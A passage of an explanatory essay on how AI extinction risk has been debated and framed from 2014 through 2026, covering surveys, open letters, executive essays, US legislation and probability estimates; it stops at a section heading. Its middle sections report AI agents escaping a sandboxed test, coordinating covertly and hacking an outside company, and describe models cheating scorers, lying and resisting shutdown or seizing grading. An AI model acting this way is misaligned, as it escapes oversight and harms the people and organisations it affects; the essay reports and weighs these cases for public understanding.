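# Whether AI risk is taken seriously, and how its framing affects its reception

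## What it means for AI risk to be taken seriously, and how the question arose

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Most scenarios involve either misuse, in which a state or a criminal group turns AI into a weapon, or loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer stop or reverse what they do. The fear is much older than today's AI systems. As ABC News recalled in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), the mathematician Alan Turing was already saying in 1951 that he expected machines to end up in charge. Within ten years, according to the same article, another mathematician, Norbert Wiener, had warned that intelligent machines would pursue aims of their own and that people would be unable to stop them.

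Since about 2014, researchers have disagreed about whether this danger exists and how large it is. Researchers, politicians, journalists and company executives have also disagreed about whether the claim deserves a serious hearing or is closer to science fiction, a sales pitch or a way of distracting from the harm AI does now.

### Four meanings of "taken seriously"

Taking AI risk seriously can mean at least four different things. People can say, when asked, that the risk is real or plausible. They can rank it high among their concerns without being prompted, even compared with rent, wages or war, which opinion researchers call salience. They can act on it by signing petitions, protesting, donating or voting, or by holding back a product if they run a company. And institutions can treat it as a legitimate subject, as when a legislature holds hearings on it, a ministry hires staff for it,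 or a university lets people build careers on it.

In the United States in the autumn of 2026, agreement that AI is a serious risk did not clearly lead to action on it. In a September Politico poll, reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams, 63% of Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that AI could destroy humanity. On 3 November, voters in many places decided on proposals about data centres, the large computing sites where AI companies train and run their systems, and most voted against them. But Tom's Hardware, in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*, traced much of the backlash to electricity bills, noise and other local effects, so even voters who believed AI might end humanity may well have been voting about their power bills. The subject had standing in Congress, which had before it a bill to ban AI systems smarter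 than people, but Congress had not passed the bill.

People who confuse these meanings tend to claim more than their evidence supports. A campaigner who cites a poll majority as a mandate for a ban has evidence only of assent, and a sceptic who points to a thinly attended protest has evidence about action but very little about belief. None of the four directly shows whether the danger is real, because newspapers can give a false claim heavy front-page coverage and almost everyone can ignore a true one for decades.

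### Arguments about the danger, arguments about the speaker, and frames

Take the claim that AI systems could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. Here are two replies to it, both adapted from positions that the Los Angeles Times set out in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*:

- "That is unlikely, because even a very capable AI would need people to build and run things for it in the physical world, and people could cut it off."
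- "That is unlikely, because the companies saying so want regulation that would keep new competitors out."

The reply about the physical world is an object-level argument. It addresses whether the danger exists, based on how AI systems work and what they do, and can be tested without knowing who offered it. The reply about competitors is a reputational argument, which supports or opposes a claim based on the motives, associations, standing or track record of whoever makes it. That reply could be entirely right about the companies without helping to answer the question of control.

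Reputational arguments can also support a claim. When Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate in December 2026 that many of the world's most knowledgeable people think AI is beyond our control, he was asking colleagues to trust the standing of experts. Most people, including senators, cannot inspect an unreleased AI model, so they have to rely partly on testimony. A later section covers the hard question of when that is reasonable.

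A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first, such as extinction, jobs, children, security or corporate power. In a widely used definition, the communication scholar Robert Entman wrote in his 1993 article *Framing* that to frame is to select some aspects of reality and make them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an account of its causes, a moral judgement or a remedy. Two people can frame the same event differently without either lying. When AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI spoke of a "significant security incident", which suggests that the remedy is better security. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, wrote that the agents had behaved as a "fanatically devoted collective" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*), which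 leads readers to ask what goals the agents had and how they acquired them.

### 2014 to 2016: a book, a joke about Mars and a survey

The modern dispute starts with *Superintelligence*, which the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine able to improve its own design might come to far exceed human abilities, and that its intelligence would not by itself give it good intentions, since almost any level of ability can be combined with almost any goal. Whatever its goal, such a machine would have reasons to gather resources and to prevent people from switching it off. People would therefore need to work out how to control it before it existed, because they might not get another try. Elon Musk recommended the book to his followers that summer and added that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

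Many people who built AI systems for a living were unimpressed by the risk argument. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Critics have repeated the line ever since, usually to deny the risk. But Ng allowed that killer robots might arrive in the far future, and argued only that nobody should spend time on them now. His comparison depended entirely on the technology being distant.

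In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle what experts thought about superintelligence in an article for *MIT Technology Review*. He had asked the 193 fellows of the main American AI association when they expected it, using Bostrom's definition (an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field). Eighty replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said between ten and 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni added the last two groups together and concluded that 92.5% saw superintelligence as beyond the foreseeable horizon. The article's headline was a stronger claim, that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

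Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the field's standard textbook, replied in the same magazine in November. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. A fellow who expected it in forty years and feared it would have been counted in his 92.5%. Bostrom's argument had never depended on superintelligence being near. They also cited a survey by Bostrom and his colleague Vincent Müller in which more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity.

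Dafoe and Russell were plainly right on the narrow point that nobody can infer an opinion about risk from an answer about timing. Etzioni had a fair complaint that Bostrom and Müller had drawn some of their respondents from conferences that attracted people already interested in the subject. Both sides had shifted from arguing about the machines to arguing about the experts, and each wanted to show that the people who knew most agreed with them.

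### 2023: the pause letter and the extinction statement

For some years after that, the question stayed mostly among specialists. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 let hundreds of millions of people try an AI system for themselves. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. A week later, on 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training more powerful models for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk, Russell and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, but no leading laboratory paused.

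On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not call on anyone in particular to act, and it drew signatures that a call to stop would never have drawn, from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei. Bengio also signed, as did Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak freely. Opponents could still call the idea wrong after this, but they could no longer deny that serious people in the field held it.

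Governments followed within months. President Biden signed an executive order on AI oversight in October, and in November the British government gathered 28 countries at Bletchley Park for a summit on AI safety, where China signed the same declaration as the United States. AI risk had gained institutional standing quickly, well before any comparable change in what companies did.

Amodei, who had signed the one-sentence statement, wrote in his September 2026 essay that pausing made little sense in 2023. He argued that the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and that researchers would have learned little from studying them for longer. Supporters of the pause letter can reply that a pause was also meant to allow time for laws and treaties, which do not require a dangerous model to experiment on.

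### 2024 and 2025: competition and security

Political support for AI safety measures then weakened. In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, vetoed a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. According to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026), he waited more than 16 months to issue a fuller order of his own. At the next international summit, in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told the other delegations that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration, and that same week the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

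In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Amodei blamed some of the people who had warned about AI risk for the backlash that followed. His impression was that the least sensible voices became the most prominent in 2023 and 2024, used language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 opportunity rather than risk was driving political decisions. This is one participant's reading, and he had an interest in a milder tone. A simpler explanation may be that a new president had different priorities and spending on data centres had become a large part of American economic growth, so the administration had reasons to favour the industry however politely anyone had argued for caution.

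The warnings continued and became blunter. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that building superintelligent AI would kill everyone and calls for an international halt. Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to start the debate, on internet forums, and had originally expected AI to be friendly. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely, and strong public support. The more than 100,000 signatories ranged from Hinton and Bengio to Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Prince Harry. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement acknowledging the danger, but they did not sign this call to ban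 what they were building.

According to a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026, the pessimists had seemed to be losing for most of the previous two years. The article said attention had gone to how AI might help or harm the economy, even as researchers noticed models with a worrying tendency to scheme.

### July and August 2026: the Hugging Face incident

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been testing the hacking ability of agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed environment, and the researchers did not know that they had left it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a *Brief independent investigation* on 26 August. It found that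 about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had traded over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the software that scored their work operated.

Other companies soon reported incidents like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had hacked into three outside organisations during tests, and Meta reported a similar case in early August. According to ABC News, some observers pointed out that people had switched off some guardrails in the OpenAI and Anthropic cases.

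Nobody was hurt in the episode and the economic damage was minimal, as Amodei conceded. One can also describe it as plain negligence by a company that failed to lock its test environment. But it weakened two of the points on which sceptics had relied. Hundreds of agents had coordinated for an end that nobody gave them, outside any laboratory demonstration staged to produce such behaviour, and their makers had not noticed at the time. The incident cannot show that more capable agents would do the same thing on a catastrophic scale, or that people would fail to stop them. Extrapolating from it, Amodei said he worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm might take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

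Also in July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including several lab co-founders, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to coordinate a global slowdown. In August, Sanders wrote to the heads of the AI companies and asked them to pause.

### September 2026: the front pages

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public statement that the leading companies were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who leads one of the company's safety teams and did not resign, wrote that he and his colleagues earnestly believed AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Paul Christiano, a respected researcher who had written an influential 2016 paper on AI safety with Amodei, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, as Chivers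 (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Researchers had said comparable things for years, but seldom while employed at the company in question and six weeks after a publicly documented incident.

On Saturday 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In January he had written that much stronger action might one day be right, but only with stronger evidence of imminent and concrete danger. He now said he had been convinced by the Hugging Face incident and by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing part of the work of building their successors. He wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since roughly the summer. Pacing did not mean halting, he added. He proposed that each company give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, and that companies in democratic countries agree on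 safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He also proposed that governments seek an understanding with authoritarian states to the extent they can verify one. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

Other executives supported him within a day or so. Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and said that OpenAI would also take in evaluators. He told *Fortune* that he would delay OpenAI's public share sale until at least 2027 because of safety concerns, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Musk endorsed the essay but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That is a considerable qualification,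 because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of a company's internal test and included a model that no customer had yet used. Hassabis also gave his support. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips on which AI runs, did not. He and Trump agreed, over speakerphone during a podcast recording, that people were being far too alarmist.

Trump gave the sharpest reply of any head of government. On Monday 14 September he posted that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX", and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He gave few arguments about the risk itself. He and his allies mostly either commented on the people giving the warnings or framed the issue as a race with China, in which whoever wins AI wins and slowing down means defeat. House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same framing on television, saying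 that hasty regulation would lose the race and threaten every American.

Officials' remarks about the AI executives' motives were inconsistent. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the president, told the executives to slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, but to stop pretending that their motive was purely altruistic when they faced enormous liability for any damaging cyberattack. Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* quoted Vance as saying that companies begging the government to regulate them felt to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". On the same day, Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy. If the rules would ruin the companies, they are unlikely to be asking for them to get rich, and Vance's suspicion loses most of its basis. Trump's objection fails if the rules would instead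 protect the companies.

Suspicion came from the left too. Natasha Lennard argued in The Intercept, also on 14 September, that the executives' talk of doom drew attention away from data centres and AI weapons while they grew very rich (Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). Most leading Democrats, however, took the danger seriously. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, called it "very real", and many of the party's candidates raised it alongside job losses, inequality and electricity prices. Abroad, the Chinese government dismissed Amodei's proposal as a Cold War playbook, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, which also quotes the state-run *Global Times* accusing Washington of wanting a monopoly. Amodei's proposal lent that charge some support, since he wanted the United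 States to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips during any slowdown, as The Indian Express noted in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Institutions moved at very different speeds. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats had asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress passed safeguards. Two years after his veto, Newsom signed bills creating a system of independent verifiers and a register of AI auditors for California. Sanders and Bannon headlined the same forum in Washington. On 23 September, Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Representative Greg Casar of Texas followed in the House a day later.

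By the time of the House text, existential risk had gone from the subject of Ng's joke to a defined term in draft legislation. According to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities across most fields or that can take actions capable of destroying or disempowering humanity. It would stop the training of any system above 10²⁵ computing operations until the new department had its staff and rules in place, and people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills then went to committee.

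At the end of the month, Trump and six executives (Altman, Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which companies are to have internal and external auditors assess their safety. The accord is voluntary, and Trump called the approach self-policing. His government also arranged a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Trump had therefore acted on part of a danger he had called a hoax, and Huang had signed without ever saying that he believed in it.

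### October to December 2026

The midterm elections of 3 November gave Democrats both houses of Congress. More than half of voters told NBC's exit poll that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), though the subject had hardly featured in earlier campaigns. But the figure combines AI with data centres, which voters may feel quite differently about, so it could include people worried about water or power prices as well as people worried about extinction. The day after the vote, Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative from Arizona, asked her party to put a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence at the top of its agenda.

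Warnings from inside the industry continued. Christiano, who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September, repeated his warning in a November lecture. Inc. Russia reported that he put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 15% over three years and called the number his own subjective estimate. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that humanity should refuse a "handover" of society to machines. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* collected the reactions, which differed more than the headline suggests. The statistician Will Fithian broadly agreed with Wang but noted that he had not said Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist, said that no superintelligence was coming and that the danger lay with the people who own the technology. In London, demonstrators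 held a March Against AI Extinction.

Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), that same month. He asked for legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and the pace of the frontier generally. He still held that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable. He remained far from Ansari and Sanders on this, although all three now say in public that AI could escape human control. Disagreement among people who accept the danger had become as consequential as the dispute over whether it is real.

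By early December, several bills and drafts were circulating in Congress. They proposed federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies stop their own systems, the Associated Press reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Lawmakers had not agreed whether federal rules should override those of the states. Part of the new urgency came from a separate security scandal around Huang and the sale of chips to China. A new group called Irreplaceable opened a seven-figure campaign for a halt to all frontier development, modeled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s.

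More than two dozen House members from both parties had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write bills and to assess the causes when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised. Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, had left open the possibility of a special committee on AI. Lau and colleagues noted that some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against the idea because they wanted to keep the subject for themselves.

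## The view that the danger is real and should be judged on the arguments

Ansari, Sanders and Amodei want different laws, but they rely on much the same case that AI could escape human control. The case does not require AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. It has four steps:

1. AI systems may come to exceed people in the abilities that decide who holds power, such as research, hacking and persuasion.
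2. Present training methods do not reliably fix what goals the systems end up with.
3. Many different goals would give a system reasons to resist correction.
4. Competition between companies and between states leaves too little time to find and repair faults before the systems are too capable to stop.

If all four are true, people could lose control permanently. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) reproduces Christiano's November lectures, in which he defines a takeover as AI systems controlling what happens on Earth the way humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Predicting extinction requires the further assumption that such systems would kill people or let the environment become uninhabitable. Christiano thinks it reasonably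 likely that many people would die, but he would count the end of human self-determination as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

Russell, Kahneman and colleagues (2023) listed an irreversible loss of human control among the risks of advanced AI, but conceded that researchers disagreed about exactly how such risks arise. Much of the support proponents now cite dates from 2025 and 2026.

### Systems may come to exceed people in the abilities that matter

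Proponents see no reason why AI's abilities should stop at the human level. Their recent evidence is mostly about how fast AI is improving. METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its findings on 5 November 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), or roughly two years of progress in one. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause, attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself, and saw no significant bottleneck ahead.

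Proponents read this as the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI research done by AI keeps getting faster. Christiano believes full automation could bring more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago, according to Raj's summary in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes him putting the chance of superintelligence within one year at about a third if developers do not slow down. He also cited a benchmark of freelance jobs that take a person around ten hours. AI systems did under 2% of them acceptably a year earlier and now do about 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

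The METR finding is good evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research at one company, and weaker evidence that the process will run away. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* noted that the estimate concerns "well specified tasks" and that Anthropic's redactions kept METR from giving more detail. Users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, yet overall progress had only doubled. Either the staff overestimate how much AI helps them, or much of the work depends on things other than staff time. No one claims that products now on sale could take over. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) pointed out that the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, said deployed systems could not do this, and that Hubinger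 called the extinction risk from present chatbots low.

### Training does not reliably fix their goals

Programmers shape a language model's behaviour without writing a goal into it. They have it produce answers or carry out tasks, score the results, and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. But the score depends only on what the scorer can detect, so doing the job honestly and fooling the scorer can score equally well, and training then strengthens both behaviours.

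Christiano argues that this is already happening. He says current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. His opinion carries some weight because he helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers that made ChatGPT possible. People cannot usefully rate work they no longer understand. Christiano told reporters in October that the technique is "extremely difficult to scale" and will probably break down at some point, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*.

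Developers' other ideas include having weaker models supervise stronger ones and monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. According to Antena 3's *Avertismentul unui membru din conducerea OpenAI*, Christiano said that nobody had yet shown that these work. He put his own research centre's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it pursue what people intend) and is "not clearly on track" to have one, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026).

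It seems hard to deny that training now goes wrong in the way Christiano describes, but it is less clear whether it will keep going wrong. Companies have strong commercial reasons to repair models that cheat their customers, and Christiano himself calls the existing fixes promising but partial. Proponents reply that a partial fix offers little reassurance if a single failure in a sufficiently capable system cannot be undone.

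### Many goals give reasons to resist correction

Bostrom's point about off switches applies even to dull goals. An agent whose job is to keep a website running cannot do it if somebody switches it off, and spare money and computing power would help it do the job. It therefore has reason to avoid shutdown and seek resources, even without fearing death or wanting power. The same reasoning applies to curing a disease or getting top marks in a test, and researchers call the pattern instrumental convergence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues in *The Problem* that superintelligent systems are very likely to pursue goals in this sense, partly because systems that do so are economically useful.

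Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who shares Christiano's concern, gives a version closer to current practice. He argues that if a task is hard enough, the best way for an agent to get a high score is to seize control of the grading. People would object if they noticed, so the agent does even better if it hides what it has done or compromises the whole company.

Christiano regards the Hugging Face break-in as a small-scale event that followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt. He acknowledges that the agents did not see humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely. Those are large differences, since the argument has to establish that AIs would have that ambition. Zvi concedes that a similar episode with a stronger model could end harmlessly, for instance if the agents got their reward and then had no further use for the computers they controlled. He suspects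 that many people doubt such an incident could escalate, and that this doubt is central to the disagreement.

### Competition shortens the time for checking

Proponents say that even a careful developer doesn't have years to test each system. Coxon wrote when he resigned that people at Anthropic understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first". METR's findings lend this some support. Anthropic was speeding up while Amodei, who leads it, was asking the industry to slow down. METR also judged that the risk report Anthropic published in August understated the acceleration.

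Christiano adds that a company with poor security may be unable to slow down safely even if it wants to. Suppose it builds a very powerful model and holds it back for safety checks. If a rival steals the model in the meantime, the company is in a close race with someone less cautious, and pausing becomes much harder.

People can change this step by agreement, without a scientific discovery, which is why much of the political effort goes into it. Christiano estimates that building AI by the fastest and easiest route would carry about a 50% chance of a takeover. He hopes the real figure is much lower because he does not expect developers to go that fast, but he still calls the risk exceptionally high with realistic government action.

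### From near certainty to "meaningful risk"

People who accept all four steps still disagree widely about the odds. Hinton, asked on the BBC in September whether there was more than a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone, potentially within a decade, said that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*. Bengio told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something really bad was unacceptable to him. The informal name for such estimates is p(doom), which suggests that everyone is estimating the same thing. They are not:

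| Who | Estimate | What it refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership | upward of 90% | human extinction, without an aggressive policy response soon | MIRI |
| Christiano, November 2026 | about 50% | AI takeover, if developers take the fastest and easiest route | Christiano and Wiblin |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 4% in one year, 15% in three | catastrophic loss of control | Infobae |
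| Amodei | 10–25% | catastrophe for civilisation | IBTimes Australia |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | over 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Zeteo |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans, potentially within a decade | NDTV |

Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, because they think every way of avoiding that outcome would fail. They argue that goals set in training will not survive once a system can rewrite itself, and that engineers cannot inspect what a neural network is planning, because they grow it through training rather than design it. Their prediction applies only if someone builds superintelligence, as the "if" in their book's title indicates.

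Hinton's number reflects ignorance more than calculation. He said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk sensibly, but that it would be "very foolish" to assume it was as low as 1%. In October he gave 10% to 20% over the coming decades, but this covered a longer period than his earlier number, so it does not show that he had become more worried.

Christiano has changed his mind more about the timing of AI risk than about its likelihood. Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023) quoted him as seeing a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most people die, and perhaps a 50% chance of doom shortly after AI reaches human level. He now says his most obvious mistake was expecting slower progress.

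Differences in the estimated probability of extinction matter for policy. Someone who puts it at 90% should accept almost any alternative, including giving up superintelligence permanently. At 10%, the benefits of AI and the downsides of stopping it deserve more weight. This may be part of why Christiano favours slowing down until security and oversight improve, while Yudkowsky wants a complete halt.

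### Why a low probability can be enough

A person doesn't need to be confident in the four steps to be concerned. Someone who gives each step only a 50% chance, assuming the previous ones hold, gets a probability of about 6% for all four. According to the Chinese site DoNews, Hinton made a comparison with cars in an October interview with the *Guardian*, saying that nobody would get into one after hearing it had a 10% chance of rolling over.

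As an example with invented numbers, suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive. The expected loss (the probability multiplied by the size of the loss) is 80 million lives. Suppose also that slowing AI down for a year would cut the risk to 0.9%, but two million people would die because new medicines arrived a year later. The slowdown would save eight million lives in expectation and lose two million, so it would be worthwhile, even though the catastrophe would probably never have happened. Any reduction in risk above 0.025 percentage points would justify it.

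This reasoning holds when the probability is low, but not when it is negligible or when the measure fails to reduce it. If the initial risk were one in a million, the expected loss would be 8,000 lives, and the same slowdown would not be justified. Counting future generations would make the expected loss far larger, while counting other benefits of AI would increase what is lost through delay.

Bengio's argument from precaution does not depend on a numerical estimate of the risk. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that it was not acceptable to deploy models that could evade human control. On that view, people who impose a grave risk on everyone else should have to show that it is small, and uncertainty counts against them. But the alternatives can carry grave risks too. Yudkowsky proposed in *Time* in 2023 using air strikes to destroy data centres in countries that broke limits on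 computing power, and a policy like that could start a war between nuclear powers. Precaution seems most persuasive for measures that are fairly safe, such as more testing, better security and outside inspection.

### Why proponents think past dismissal is no answer

Proponents have several explanations for why people dismissed these arguments for so long, including the arguments' association with fiction. Hinton told the *Guardian* that a few years ago people would have regarded AI agents getting out of control and learning to communicate with one another as pure fantasy, and that all of it had now happened. He is right that a claim's resemblance to a film isn't evidence against it, though the resemblance also isn't evidence that the other events in the film will happen.

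Another reason to judge the danger on the arguments is that it has no precedent. Humanity has never made anything more intelligent than itself, so nobody can look up how often it goes wrong. Hinton sees this as a reason to worry now, because people would get no second chance if AI did take over, though some people conclude that there is nothing to worry about yet. Humans cannot have already lived through an event that ends human control, so history would contain no example of one whether the risk is large or small.

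The first advocates, including Yudkowsky, were unusual, but who they were has no bearing on whether training fixes a model's goals. Proponents often add that a Nobel laureate and the inventors of the relevant methods now make the same case. That is a fair reply to anyone who calls it a fringe idea, but it is also an appeal to reputation, so people who want the case judged on its merits cannot rely on it much.

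Hinton also has a psychological explanation for the disbelief. He thinks people understand their own minds poorly and are therefore too confident that machines lack what humans have, and he compares their resistance to the resistance Copernicus and Darwin faced. This might explain why people disbelieve, but it does not show that they are wrong, and a sceptic could just as easily attribute belief in the danger to the old appeal of apocalypse.

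### Which steps the opponents reject

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, denies that language models will reach human-level intelligence, and he expects engineers to be able to build controllable goals into the systems that do reach it. He therefore rejects the first step for present systems and the second for future ones. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that greater ability would quickly turn into power over the world, and they think companies have good commercial reasons to keep their systems under control, so they dispute the first and fourth steps.

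Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* disputes the step about resisting correction. Its two writers, who claim no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the Hugging Face agents acted of their own volition, though they accept that software can do terrible damage without volition. Proponents can accept much of this, because their argument is about what a system does in pursuit of a score, whether or not it has a will. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and author, grants that cyberattacks and biological weapons pose serious dangers but sees no credible scenario for extinction in the near term. He mainly objects to the further assumption needed to get from a disaster to human extinction.

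Other optimists reject the claim that time is too short. According to the Los Angeles Times, they point out that people adjusted and fixed problems in time with nuclear power and the Y2K computer bug. Huang objects that Hinton's number rests on neither science nor research, but this does not rebut any of the four steps. Politicians who say that America must beat China accept that there is a race and treat it as a reason to hurry. Critics such as Lennard do not have to deny any of the steps, because their complaint is that talk of doom displaces other concerns.

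## The view that talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023, four weeks after the heads of the leading AI companies signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, a later reply, reports that the editors thought fearmongering about existential risk was not constructive. Many researchers in AI ethics, a field which chiefly concerns fairness, accountability and power in current uses of AI, already held this view. In May, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), professors at the Oxford Internet Institute, had responded to Hinton's warnings by asking people to recognise science fiction presented as science and to concentrate on today's problems.

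The critics' case combines three claims:

- Attention is limited, so worry about extinction displaces worry about the harm AI does now. This is the distraction hypothesis.
- AI companies gain from talk of extinction, because it makes their products sound powerful.
- The concern about extinction grew out of an objectionable ideology.

None of these claims implies the others. Companies might profit from talk of extinction even if it doesn't draw attention away from anything else, and an idea with objectionable origins might still direct attention where it is needed. Talk of extinction could also draw attention away from present harms even if everyone who warned about it were sincere and had no financial interest in doing so.

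### The harms the critics want people to look at

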